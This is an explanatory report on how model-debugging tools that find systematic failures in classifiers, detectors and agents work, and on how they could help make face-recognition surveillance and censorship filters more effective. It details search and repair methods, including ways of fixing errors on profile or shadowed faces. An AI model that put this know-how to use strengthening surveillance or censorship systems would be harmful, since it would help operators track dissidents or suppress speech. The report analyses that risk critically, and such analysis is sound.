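# Dual-use risk of model-debugging tools: how methods that find AI failures can improve surveillance and other harmful systems

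## What these tools are and what the worry is

Model debugging is the practice of finding and fixing faults in machine learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of this work consists of finding the kinds of input on which a model fails. For example, a hospital may find that its diagnostic software does badly on children, and can then repair the software or stop using it on the children's ward. The worry is that these methods are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, because they work the same way whatever the model is for. A police force that tracks demonstrators by their faces could use them to find and fix the failures in its own model.

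### One model, from test to repair

A classifier might read chest X-rays and report whether a lung has collapsed. Its makers train it on many X-rays labeled with the right answers, using a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Then they test it on X-rays that weren't used in training and compute a loss for each, a number that measures how wrong the model is. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the lung has collapsed, the loss is about 0.11 when the model put the chance of that at 90%, and about 2.3 when it put the chance at 10%.

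An average over a whole test set can hide a group of cases where the model often fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the test X-rays show a collapsed lung. A chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, is visible in 800 of them and absent from the other 200. If the model catches 760 of the first group and 80 of the second, it catches 84% overall, which might seem acceptable, but only 40% of the cases without a drain. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes real classifiers with this problem. They relied on the drain as a cue, so they often missed collapsed lungs in patients without one, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

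The test X-rays without a drain are a slice, a subset of a dataset that shares some feature. "Collapsed lung, no drain" is a failure regime, a describable set of conditions under which the model often errs. Those conditions will also occur outside the test data, such as at the next hospital.

If the developers suspect drains and their dataset labels them, they can run a group-by-group test, which reports error rates separately for groups named in advance. Many chest X-ray datasets don't label drains. Failure-discovery tools are meant for this situation. They search a model's results for kinds of input on which it does badly, and nobody has to name those kinds first. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a recent tool of this type, gives melanoma on darker skin as an example of the failures it looks for.

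To repair the model, the developers can then collect more X-rays without drains and retrain it, or use a training method that gives the weak slice more weight. When they test it again, they usually find another problem. *GH-ESD* (2025) carried out this whole process on object detectors, which are models that locate things in images, and reported significant gains after using the slices it found to repair them. Driverless cars and armed drones both need object detection, whether to notice a cyclist or to find a truck.

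Which failures are worth fixing depends on what the owner wants. The Stanford researchers found a classifier that seemed to struggle with both photos taken inside cars and photos of racing cars. They noted that a driverless-car company might not care about the first failure, while a sports broadcaster would care a lot about the second. The search finds both, and it works the same way whether or not the owner's purpose is a decent one.

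### Harm by failing and harm by working

The X-ray classifier hurts people when it fails, and repairing it has hardly any downside, so debugging systems like this one is simply safety work.

Other systems may hurt people by working correctly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* mentions the Chinese government's use of face recognition to watch the Uyghur population, and notes that people who know about mass surveillance may stay away from protests. Better accuracy does not address that concern. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quoted in Common Dreams (2019), argued that the technology lets governments watch people constantly, secretly and without suspicion, on an unprecedented scale, whether it is "accurate or not". Automated censorship and systems that pick out people for unlawful attack also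 do the most harm when they work well. For example, a model that deletes forbidden political posts does the most damage when it catches every slang spelling and paraphrase, and the censor would consider any posts it misses to be bugs.

In this report, a "harmful system" is one whose intended use injures people or their rights, so it may do more harm when it works better. Better performance can also reduce some of the harm. For example, a surveillance system that mistakes one person for another also injures bystanders. A repaired version would injure fewer bystanders but reach more of its intended targets.

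Many real systems are hard to classify as helpful or harmful because they are both. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and an estimated 131 million Americans use it every day for tasks such as unlocking a phone. Broadly the same technology is used to watch the Uyghurs. Even the same cameras that search a crowd for a kidnapper will search it for trade unionists if someone loads a different list of faces, with no change to the model.

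The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition shows both harms. Between 2012 and 2020, its stores used the technology to spot alleged shoplifters, and false matches led staff to confront innocent customers and, in one case, to search an eleven-year-old girl. A more accurate system would have spared her, but it would also have tracked customers without their consent more reliably. Whether fixing such a system is good depends on how one weighs those two effects, so a lower error rate alone doesn't show that the fix is an improvement.

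### False matches, missed matches and the threshold

Face recognition software makes two kinds of error, which harm different people. The software turns each face into a representation, the list of numbers a model uses internally to encode an input. Similar inputs tend to get similar lists. The software compares two lists, computes a similarity score, and reports a possible match if the score is above a chosen threshold. In a false match, it identifies two different people as the same person. In a missed match, it fails to recognise a person who is in its database.

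The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs whose score reaches the threshold, and the missed match rate is the share of same-person pairs whose score falls below it. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. By the definitions in NIST (2019), a high enough threshold eliminates false matches but makes the system miss every true match. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs large public tests of this software.) Lowering both rates at once requires a model that separates same-person scores from different-person scores more cleanly, which is what the owner of a face recognition system could gain from debugging.

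The Federation of American Scientists reports that, in NIST's January 2025 results, the best system for comparing two good photographs missed about one true match in 800 at a threshold that allowed one false match in roughly 33,000 comparisons. That is accurate enough for unlocking a phone, but simple multiplication suggests that a search through 1.6 million mugshots at the same rate would return about 48 wrong people. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* cautions that a database search is more complicated than a series of single comparisons, but larger searches do tend to produce more false matches and need stricter thresholds. Poorer images also increase errors. One leading system misses about one match in 500 with mugshots, but about one in 30 when comparing a photo from an airport-style kiosk with visa pictures.

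Facial recognition software can falsely match someone who was never near the scene. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software returned him as a possible match for a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 over an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another innocent man caught up in a Jacksonville investigation, which cost him $45,000. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. By June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen.

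These men went to jail because of police decisions as well as software errors. Police arrested Gatlin without corroborating evidence. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a false match, sue the detective. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Either a better model or a detective who checked the match would probably have prevented some of these arrests.

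False matches are also more common for some groups than for others. Across the ten best systems in NIST's group-by-group tests, the false match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, whereas missed matches varied much less between groups. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because photographs from different countries differ in cameras, lighting and label reliability, but researchers do not seriously dispute that there is a gap.

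When a face recognition system misses a match, who is harmed depends on who is searching and for whom. If detectives are looking for a violent offender who is already in the database, the offender's next victim may be harmed. If the search is for a missing child, the child is harmed. But if the search is for a dissident, the miss helps the dissident and harms only the system's operator. Fixing the system can therefore help police rescue a child and also help an operator find a dissident.

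### What the makers of one tool wrote about misuse

Machine learning papers often include an impact statement, which discusses the social effects of the work. The one in *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) describes the dual-use problem unusually directly. The paper presents a tool that finds failures by searching for regions of a model's representations where the loss is high. Its impact statement first warns that the tool could give false reassurance, because it can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that a model has none. It then makes three claims about surveillance, which should be considered separately because each could be true while the others are false.

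1. Misuse is possible. It is "conceivable" that someone could use the tool to find the regimes in which a harmful system, such as surveillance technology, fails, and so make the system more effective.
2. Misuse is unavoidable, because the method is "general enough to work on a wide range of model architectures".
3. Misuse is unlikely. The authors do not see it as "a likely use case" and expect the main effect to be fairer and more robust systems.

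The surveillance paragraph is almost unchanged in the published version, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues' *The Spotlight* (2022), which appeared at a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The only difference is that the tool's name is now capitalized. The authors revised other parts of the paper, for instance adding an experiment with errors they had planted themselves, so they presumably still stood by the wording.

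The worry is plausible. On a collection of face photographs, the tool found that a model had trouble with side views, young children, shadowed or partly covered faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Security cameras produce several of these conditions. However, the model guessed people's gender rather than their identity, and the researchers did not repair the weak spots they found. The tool also needs access to the model's representations and a loss for every test image, which requires knowing the right answers. A surveillance company has all of this for its own product, but a civil liberties group that wants to expose the product's errors often has none of it.

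"Unavoidable" is a stronger word than the argument behind it can carry. Generality shows that the search cannot tell a hospital's model from a secret police force's. It does not follow that nobody can influence who gets the tool, or what a buyer may do with it. Those are questions about licences, publication and law, and the impact statement does not take them up. (The 2022 version links to openly available code, which was a choice.)

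The paper offers no evidence for its third claim, that misuse is unlikely, only an expectation. That expectation may well be right about the typical user. The published version acknowledges funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and from a Canadian defence research supplement. Defence agencies fund a great deal of general computer science, so the funding doesn't show that anybody applied the tool to surveillance, but it does suggest that fairness teams are not the only people interested in where models fail. A deeper problem is that the paper treats fairness and surveillance as separate, when a police force that fixes its system's errors on Black faces in poor light is improving both.

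Most evidence on how owners respond to news of a failure comes from tests that measured face recognition separately for groups the testers had chosen beforehand. Applying this evidence to tools like the Spotlight requires assuming that owners will treat an unanticipated failure found by a tool much as they treat one that an outside tester has already named and measured.

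## How the tools find where a model fails

To find the kinds of input a model handles badly, rather than stray mistakes, a search has to look for high losses among similar inputs. Simply sorting test results by loss and looking at the worst ones works less well, because mislabeled examples can fill the top of the list. When d'Eon and colleagues tried this on a model that judges whether Amazon reviews are positive or negative, almost all the top results were reviews with the wrong label. For example, a complaint that a CD was "a waste of money" was filed under four or five stars, though the model had read it correctly.

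### The Spotlight, step by step

The Spotlight tool represents each example with the numbers from the model's final hidden layer, the last list of numbers the model computes before it gives an answer. If the list has 512 numbers, each example is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The tool looks for the region of this space where the average loss is highest.

The region has a centre, μ, and a precision, τ, which sets how narrow it is. An example at position x gets the weight

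k = max(1 − τ(x − μ)², 0)

where (x − μ)² is the squared distance from the centre. An example exactly at the centre gets a weight of 1. The weight falls with distance and is 0 for anything far enough away. The tool multiplies each loss by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. It then adjusts the centre and the precision, a little at a time, to make this weighted average as high as possible.

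In a toy version with six examples, the representation is a single number, so all the points lie on a line. The table shows each point's loss and its weight under a spotlight centred at 9 with a precision of 0.25. The tool uses the bottom row later, when it looks for a second failure.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
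| Weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Loss left for the next search | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.2 |

The weighted average is (0.75 × 0.9 + 1 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.8) ÷ 2.5, or 0.91, whereas the plain average of the six losses is 0.52. The same spotlight centred on 1 would score 0.14. Moving the centre from 9 to 8.5 would raise the score to 0.92, because the loss at 8 is higher than the loss at 10. The real tool makes thousands of small adjustments like this.

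Without another rule, the search would end with a spotlight too small to be useful. At a precision of 1, only the example at 9 has any weight, and the score is 1.0. The user therefore sets a minimum total weight, S. If S is 2, the spotlight in the table is large enough because its weights add up to 2.5, but the one-example spotlight is too small.

The tool enforces the minimum with a penalty instead of a strict cut-off. It starts with a spotlight wide enough to cover the whole dataset. Whenever the total weight falls below S plus a margin, it subtracts a penalty from the score, and the penalty grows the further the weight falls. The margin is very large at first and shrinks to 5% of S during the search, so the spotlight narrows gradually. Finding each spotlight took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

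Choosing S takes judgement. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. The smallest spotlights held too few examples to show what they had in common, and the largest were too broad. They settled on 2% for images, which a person can scan quickly, and 5% for everything else.

To look for another failure, the tool lowers the losses that the spotlight has already covered and searches again. It multiplies each loss by 1 − k/(the largest k), which gives the bottom row of the table. A spotlight that stayed at 9 would now score 0.13, and one at 1 would score 0.14, so a search at this width moves to the left-hand group, even though the model does well on that group. The tool returns as many spotlights as the user asks for, so the user has to notice when they no longer show failures.

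### What the Spotlight found

The experiment on faces used FairFace, a set of about 100,000 photographs roughly balanced across seven races and two genders. Crowd workers had labeled each face with its apparent age, race and gender. d'Eon and colleagues trained a small standard image classifier to predict gender, then ran the Spotlight on photographs held out of training, with the spotlight size set at 2%. The first five spotlights picked out the five weak spots already mentioned, from side views to Asian faces, although the tool had no demographic labels. The researchers checked the labels afterwards and found that the ages and races in the spotlights matched these descriptions. By contrast, the faces with the highest individual losses were a mix of blurred, badly lit and half-cropped pictures.

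A group-by-group test could have found the failures on children and Asian faces, because FairFace labels age and race. It would have missed the failures on side views and shadowed faces unless someone had labeled those too. A discovery tool could help the owner of a surveillance system find such unlabeled failures.

The Spotlight also worked well on the Amazon reviews. Its first spotlight there picked out reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had learned the task only from English sentences.

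Other results were weaker. On 6,000 chest X-rays, the Spotlight picked out images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast. Both groups were easy to spot in a plain list of the worst errors, so the researchers were "unconvinced" that the tool had helped. They noted that they had no training in radiology and might have missed what the images in other spotlights had in common. On a question-answering model, the spotlights tended to pick out questions about packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest losses, but revealed little beyond the topics.

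The Spotlight did worse in a later comparison. *CB-SLICE* tested several tools on models with known biases, using a measure called Precision@10. For each known failing group, this measure takes the ten examples that a tool ranks as most typical of its best-matching slice and gives the share that belong to the group. The Spotlight scored between 0.00 and 0.25. One of the benchmarks, Waterbirds, shows most water birds against water and most land birds against land, so a model can do well by using only the background. d'Eon and colleagues had themselves predicted that such a model's representations would mostly describe backgrounds, and that no spotlight could then pick out the type of bird.

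The makers of a rival tool reported the low scores, and the measure does not credit a tool for finding real failures that the testers had not listed. Even so, the scores suggest that the FairFace result depended partly on the model's representations, which happened to separate side views from frontal ones.

### Other designs

The Stanford researchers who described the collapsed-lung classifiers built a tool called Domino. It encodes each image with CLIP, a separate model that gives similar representations to a picture and to a phrase describing it, instead of using the failing model's own representations. Domino then clusters the images by their CLIP representation, the right answer and the failing model's answer, so images in a cluster tend to look alike and to be misclassified in the same way. Finally, it searches for a phrase that fits each cluster.

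An outsider can run Domino because it doesn't need access to the failing model's internals. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) adapts it for independent auditors of medical software and tests it on chest X-ray classifiers with deliberately planted faults. In one test, the classifier's training data included very few side-on X-rays of enlarged hearts. Clustering by image alone reached a Precision@10 of 0.62, compared with 0.30 for pooling all the errors. Adding the text of the X-ray's data file raised the score to 0.76. When the planted fault was wrong labels in the training data, only three of the seven versions did better than pooling.

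Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, also used CLIP but replaced the clusters with a dividing line. For each class, they trained a linear classifier to predict whether the failing model would get an image right, from the image's CLIP representation alone. The direction perpendicular to the dividing line runs from easy images to hard ones, and the method picks captions from a prepared list by how far they point toward the hard end.

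One test of the method used a model that judged whether faces were old or young, trained on data in which most old faces were men's and most young faces were women's. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged. If the linear classifier cannot predict errors on images it hasn't seen, the errors probably follow no simple pattern. The method fits only one linear classifier per class, so it may fail to separate two unrelated failures in the same class.

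These searches assume that examples with similar representations share something a person could name. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on celebrity photographs, each labeled for 40 attributes. Two photographs that shared at least five attributes still had a 34% chance of being further apart in CLIP's representation space than two photographs picked at random.

PRIME starts by having a tagging model list what is in each image, then tries combinations of up to four tags. It keeps a combination if accuracy drops sharply on images that have all of the tags and if removing any one tag from the combination raises accuracy. For example, a classifier that recognised 86% of apes overall recognised only 42% when the tags "black", "hang" and "branch" all applied. On new images the figure was 41%, compared with about 55% for any two of the tags and about 70% for any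 one. PRIME can't find failures that the tagging model has no words for.

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) studied a model that detected eyeglasses with over 99% accuracy. They paid crowd workers a dollar to look at three of its errors and write down why they thought it had failed. Ten AI practitioners then explored the 163 reports. Seven suspected that the model had trouble with thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected dark lenses.

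The researchers imagined the detector in a passport-control kiosk, where travellers could type in a complaint when it got their glasses wrong. Such complaints could reveal problems missing from the test data, but they also depend on people's willingness to help. A traveller stuck at a kiosk has a reason to report the fault. A protester whom a street camera failed to recognise usually doesn't know about it and would be unlikely to report it.

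The newer *GH-ESD*, from researchers at Apple, analyzes individual objects within an image. A language model takes a short description of the task and lists conditions likely to cause errors, such as a bicycle at night. It adds conditions from captions of the test images. A model that handles pictures and text then estimates, for each object, the probability that a condition applies. The tool keeps the condition only if errors become more common as that probability rises.

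To test *GH-ESD*, three computer vision researchers defined 42 failure groups in a set of more than 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking them. On the object-detection groups, *GH-ESD* reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for the best competing method. Conditions drawn from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 by themselves, while conditions drawn from the data scored only 0.21. A well-informed person could therefore probably have guessed most of the failures in this benchmark, which is unsurprising because experts had defined them. More than 3,000 of the images came from a face-detection dataset, and one condition the researchers examined closely was "faces partially hidden by objects", which a camera system has to locate before it can recognise them.

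*CB-SLICE* requires the most from its user because it works only on concept bottleneck models. These models first predict features that people have named, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a mole, and then use those features to predict the answer. The tool identifies the features that most influence the wrong answers, groups the errors by the model's predictions for those features, and reports which features underlie each group. Its Precision@10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino. In a task that required adding two handwritten digits, it also found that the model often read a 3 on the right as a 2, a failure that nobody had planted.

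Both sets of scores measure how well a tool recovers groups that the testers had already named. People use these tools to find failures that nobody has named, and the evidence that they can do this is weaker. *CB-SLICE*, for instance, evaluates its unexpected findings only by inspection.

| Tool | What it needs besides test examples with right answers | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | The model's representations | Groups of examples, without a description |
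| Domino | The model's answers; CLIP | Clusters, each with a phrase |
| Failure directions | The model's answers; CLIP; a list of possible captions | A ranking from easy to hard in each class, with captions |
| PRIME | The model's answers; a tagging model | Combinations of tags, with the accuracy for each |
| Crowdsourced reports | People to look at the errors | Written guesses about causes |
| *GH-ESD* | The model's answers for each object; a language model and an image-text model | Conditions in plain words, with matching objects |
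| *CB-SLICE* | A concept bottleneck model; labels for its features | Groups of errors, with the features behind them |

Only the Spotlight and *CB-SLICE* require access to the model's internals. The other tools only require running labeled examples through a product and recording its answers, which a customer or outside auditor may be able to do as well as the manufacturer can.

### Language models that write the tests

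Apart from the crowdsourced reports, these tools search through examples already collected. A language model can write new ones. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model access to web search and a programming environment, and has it write questions with checkable answers for another model to attempt. The search alternates between writing questions on topics unlike any tried so far and making small changes to an earlier question, such as swapping a name, to see whether an error recurs.

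To decide which earlier question to build on next, the tool gives each candidate a score:

failure rate + β√(ln N ÷ n)

Here n is the number of times the tool has already built on that question, N is the same count for its parent question, and β sets how much extra weight goes to questions that have been tried less often. In an invented example, N is 100 and β is 0.5. A question that has led to 20 failures in 50 attempts scores 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. One that has led to a single failure in 5 attempts scores 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68, so the tool tries that one next, because so few attempts may have missed a weak spot. At the end, a language model describes what the failures in each cluster have in common, using similar questions that the target answered correctly to identify where the problem stops.

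Several of the same researchers then turned to agents, which are language models with software that lets them carry out tasks such as editing files. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build tasks, each with a working environment and an automatic checker. Fair tasks were hard to build. Of 1,451 attempts, 349 failed a basic check that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A reviewing model rejected another 638, most often because an agent could have passed without doing the work.

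The surviving tasks produced 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of model and software, which the tool grouped under 536 descriptions. Some agents planned a step and never took it. Others researched a question until time ran out and never created the file the user had asked for. Two people checked a sample of 30 failures and accepted 90% of the descriptions.

ProbeAgent also tests its own explanations, since a language model can produce a convincing explanation for almost any single failure. If it attributes a failure to forgetting to save the result, for example, it builds new tasks on other subjects that also require saving a result, and runs the same agent on them. For 48 of the 119 explanations tested, the failure never recurred. Only 20 met the standard for a real habit, which required the failure to recur in at least two-thirds of three or more new tasks. For the others, the failure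 recurred only sometimes or there were too few new tasks to judge.

The two tools only need to give the target questions or tasks and check the results, so the same approach should also work on systems with harmful purposes. A censor could have a language model write thousands of disguised versions of a banned slogan and record which ones get past the filter. The censor would know in advance that the filter should block every version, so any that got through would be a failure. Neither project tried anything like this.

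### Whether people read the results correctly

A person usually has to look at a tool's output and decide what the problem is. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a model to detect everyday objects such as trains and broccoli, then showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images on which it often failed. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and others were randomly chosen errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then gathered other images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below normal.

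Of the 136 descriptions for which enough images were found, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three students described each group of images from the two tools. All three agreed in only a quarter of cases, such as "broccoli on pizza", and all three differed in 30%.

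Groups with an obvious common theme were no more trustworthy than groups in general. When a description fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all of the two tools' groups. The researchers think this is because the tools are designed to select errors. Suppose a model misses stop signs in 10 out of 200 snowy photographs. A tool may group those 10 together, and people looking at them will conclude that snow is the problem, even though the model is right in 95% of snowy scenes. Cabrera and colleagues pointed out that crowdsourced reports have the same weakness, because people describe only the errors.

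This applies to the FairFace result too. The researchers chose the description "side views" by looking at the pictures and did not report measuring the model's accuracy on a fresh set of side views. The description is plausible, since a profile hides much of the face, but a developer would want to test it before spending money on new training data. Going by the study's results, a surveillance company that skipped this test might put half its effort into fixing problems its system doesn't have. But the test takes little work for anyone with plenty of labeled images. The study was also small, and experienced engineers who know their own product might do better than students.

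### When a search finds nothing

The warning about false reassurance in the Spotlight's impact statement also applies to the other tools. The simplest reason is that the test data may not contain the problem. A tool given only daytime photographs can't discover a failure that occurs only at night. Sometimes the data contains too few examples to confirm a problem. *GH-ESD*, for instance, could not determine whether a detector had trouble with cars largely hidden by trees.

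Even when the data contains the problem, a tool's settings can hide it. In a test set of 10,000 images, a 2% spotlight needs a total weight of at least 200. Suppose the model fails badly on 50 similar images, with a loss of 2 each, and the losses around them are only 0.1. A spotlight on those 50 images can score at most (50 × 2 + 150 × 0.1) ÷ 200, or about 0.58. A broad region of mildly difficult images with an average loss of 0.6 would score higher. The user might still find the smaller group in a later spotlight, if they asked for enough spotlights and recognised the group when they saw it.

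Researchers can measure how often the tools miss faults by planting some in a model. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, did this with artificial images. They found that success depended on how many blind spots a model had and which visual features defined them, neither of which a developer knows about a real model. In the chest X-ray experiments by Liu and colleagues, every model had a planted fault that lowered accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. When the training data was mislabeled, the version of the tool that used only the X-rays' data files found no valid slice in more than half of its runs.

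The same caution applies to the agent tests. ProbeAgent recorded 105 failures for Claude Sonnet 5 when the model ran in one software package and none when it ran in another, called Aider. Huang and colleagues warn that such counts come from searches that proceeded differently for each system, so finding no failures doesn't show that the model was reliable in Aider.

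## How a found failure becomes a stronger system

To fix a face recognition system that misses people seen from the side, its owner needs to know why it misses them. After interviewing engineers, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) distinguished two causes of such failures in *HiBug2*. The training data may contain too few such cases or teach the model a misleading cue, or the task itself may be hard because the object is tiny, blurred or half hidden. More data should help with a gap in the training data, but may do little when the image contains too little information.

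Comparing where different models fail can help show whether the task is hard or the data has gaps. Chen and colleagues measured how much the worst tenth of each model's slices overlapped between models. The overlap was 86% for four object detectors, which suggested that the task was hard, but only 31% for three models that classified bears, which suggested gaps in the data. This evidence is imperfect, since three of the four detectors had learned from the same public dataset and could have shared its gaps.

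### Collecting more examples

The most direct way to fix a failure is to collect labeled examples of the kind of input the model fails on and retrain it on them. HiBug2, like PRIME, looks for combinations of tags on which accuracy is low. It then picks matching images from a pool of unused ones, starting with the worst combinations. Chen and colleagues compared this with adding the same number of random images, using a separate test set.

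| Task | Score before | With random extra images | With images from weak slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Locating people's joints | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 65.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 |

For bears, more than half of the gain came from having more data. For cars and pedestrians, random images hardly helped, so nearly all of the gain came from knowing where the model was weak. This counts slightly against the idea that detectors fail mainly because the task is hard.

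Jain and colleagues got a smaller benefit from targeting. They removed three-quarters of one subtype from each of 20 categories in a training set, for example most of the beavers from "aquatic mammals". Adding 100 images per category that their method had flagged as hard raised overall accuracy from 69.6% to 72.0%, while adding the same number of random images raised it to 71.2%. The advantage was clearer on the rare subtypes, which the method was meant to improve.

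A narrow repair can also make a model worse elsewhere. Chen and colleagues retrained their bear classifier on just 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy on such bears rose from 50.0% to 87.5%, and it improved slightly on images that shared one of those features, such as other white bears. Its accuracy on unrelated images fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, probably because the model overfit to the 20 pictures. Mixing the new pictures with the old training data would probably have prevented much of this drop.

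HiBug2 can also help an owner find failures before they show up in the test data. It can propose possible weak slices by replacing a tag in a known one with a similar tag, or by asking a language model what is likely to be difficult. Performance on the proposed slices was between 8% and 65% lower than normal, depending on the task and the method.

For face recognition, this kind of repair requires pictures of known people taken from the side and in bad light. An operator with street cameras can keep collecting pictures taken in these conditions, but someone still has to identify the people in them.

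### Making artificial examples

When real examples are scarce, an image generator can make synthetic ones. Some discovery tools produce written descriptions, which can serve as instructions to the generator, as Rezaei and colleagues pointed out. It is hard to get images that show the right thing and otherwise resemble the real data.

*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates new images from real training images, keeping the outlines of each photograph and changing only the features on which the model is weak. In one experiment, the model had to judge whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and it did badly on people with red hair, brown skin or a sad expression. The generator gave existing faces those features, and a second model discarded any image that lacked the intended feature or no longer matched its label. About 70–80% of the images passed. Making 1,000 images took an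 hour on one graphics processor, and checking them took another ten minutes.

Adding 1,000 of these images to 80,000 real ones raised overall accuracy from 90.68% to 91.69% and cut the number of rare features on which the model was weak from ten to four. Adding 10,000 images brought almost no further improvement. In another experiment on household objects, adding 100 artificial images raised accuracy on fabric-textured objects from 65.9% to 75.6%.

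The fabric result may be weaker than it sounds. The percentages match 27 and then 31 correct answers out of 41, so the gain could come from just four images. Xu and colleagues also measured the repair on the same images they had used to choose the weak slices. A slice that scored badly partly by chance will tend to score better after any retraining.

Their most useful result for a developer may be a repair that backfired. In one model, red hair was rare in the data but not a weakness. Adding red-haired faces lowered the model's accuracy on red-haired people by 0.81 points, whereas adding faces with yellow hair, a real weakness, raised accuracy on those by 5.14 points. A developer who misreads a discovery tool's output could therefore make the model slightly worse while trying to repair it.

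Jain and colleagues generated 100 images per class from descriptions such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass" and retrained the last layer of their model. The model improved on the hard cases, but its overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%.

Some researchers are already making artificial data for surveillance. *A Deep Learning Approach for Facial Attribute Manipulation and Reconstruction* (2025), from Kingston University, describes a system that generates varied faces to fill gaps in training data and sharpens unclear faces in surveillance footage. The paper presents fairer results and more accurate surveillance as a single benefit. The work started from weaknesses that were already known rather than ones found by a discovery tool. The test used celebrity photographs, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform in the street.

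*CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) tested systems on security-camera images. The most accurate one had been trained on sharp photographs that the researchers had artificially degraded. But the models still performed poorly on real footage, which is degraded in messier ways.

### Training on the worst group

Developers can also repair a model without any new images, by changing what the training procedure tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Worst-group training instead looks for

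min over θ of max over g of L(g, θ)

where θ stands for the model's internal numbers and L(g, θ) is its average loss on group g. In words, it looks for the model whose worst group does as well as possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of training faces look straight at the camera and 2% are in profile. Model A has a loss of 0.2 on frontal faces and 1.5 on profiles. Model B has 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training selects A because its average loss is lower: 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1.5, or about 0.23, compared with about 0.31 for B. Worst-group training selects B because its highest group loss is 0.6, compared with 1.5 for A. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses as it runs, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

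This requires knowing which examples belong to which group, which a discovery tool can identify. *GH-ESD* found that object detectors had trouble with bicycles partly hidden by a person. The researchers used the tool to score the training images for this condition, then gave high-scoring images more weight when retraining the model. Its detection score for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 on a standard 100-point measure. Retraining on all the bicycle images without the extra weight raised it only to 28.6.

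Jain and colleagues tried a simpler version on their model that classified faces as old or young. They doubled the loss for every training face that their method flagged as hard, and compared this with doubling it for all the old women and young men, the two groups they had made rare in the training data.

| Accuracy on | Before | Flagged faces count double | Known failing groups count double |
|---|---|---|---|
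| Young men | 56.8% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Old women | 54.2% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| Young women | 91.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Old men | 90.4% | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| All faces | 79.5% | 79.6% | 79.7% |

The search worked very well, since its flags helped almost as much as the true group labels. But the repair was weak. The model's accuracy on old women was still not much above the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers, and even using the true group labels added only about three points. A likely reason is that the model already got nearly every training face right, and doubling a loss close to zero changes very little.

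d'Eon and colleagues had even less luck when they tried to train directly against the Spotlight. Their idea was to let the tool find the region with the highest loss, retrain the model with more weight on that region, and repeat. With spotlights covering 10% of the data, this made little difference, and the model improved more slowly than in ordinary training. With spotlights covering 1%, the model "struggled to learn anything" and its performance swung wildly from one pass through the data to the next. One possible explanation is that the model kept fixing one small region at the expense of the others, so the spotlight simply moved on.

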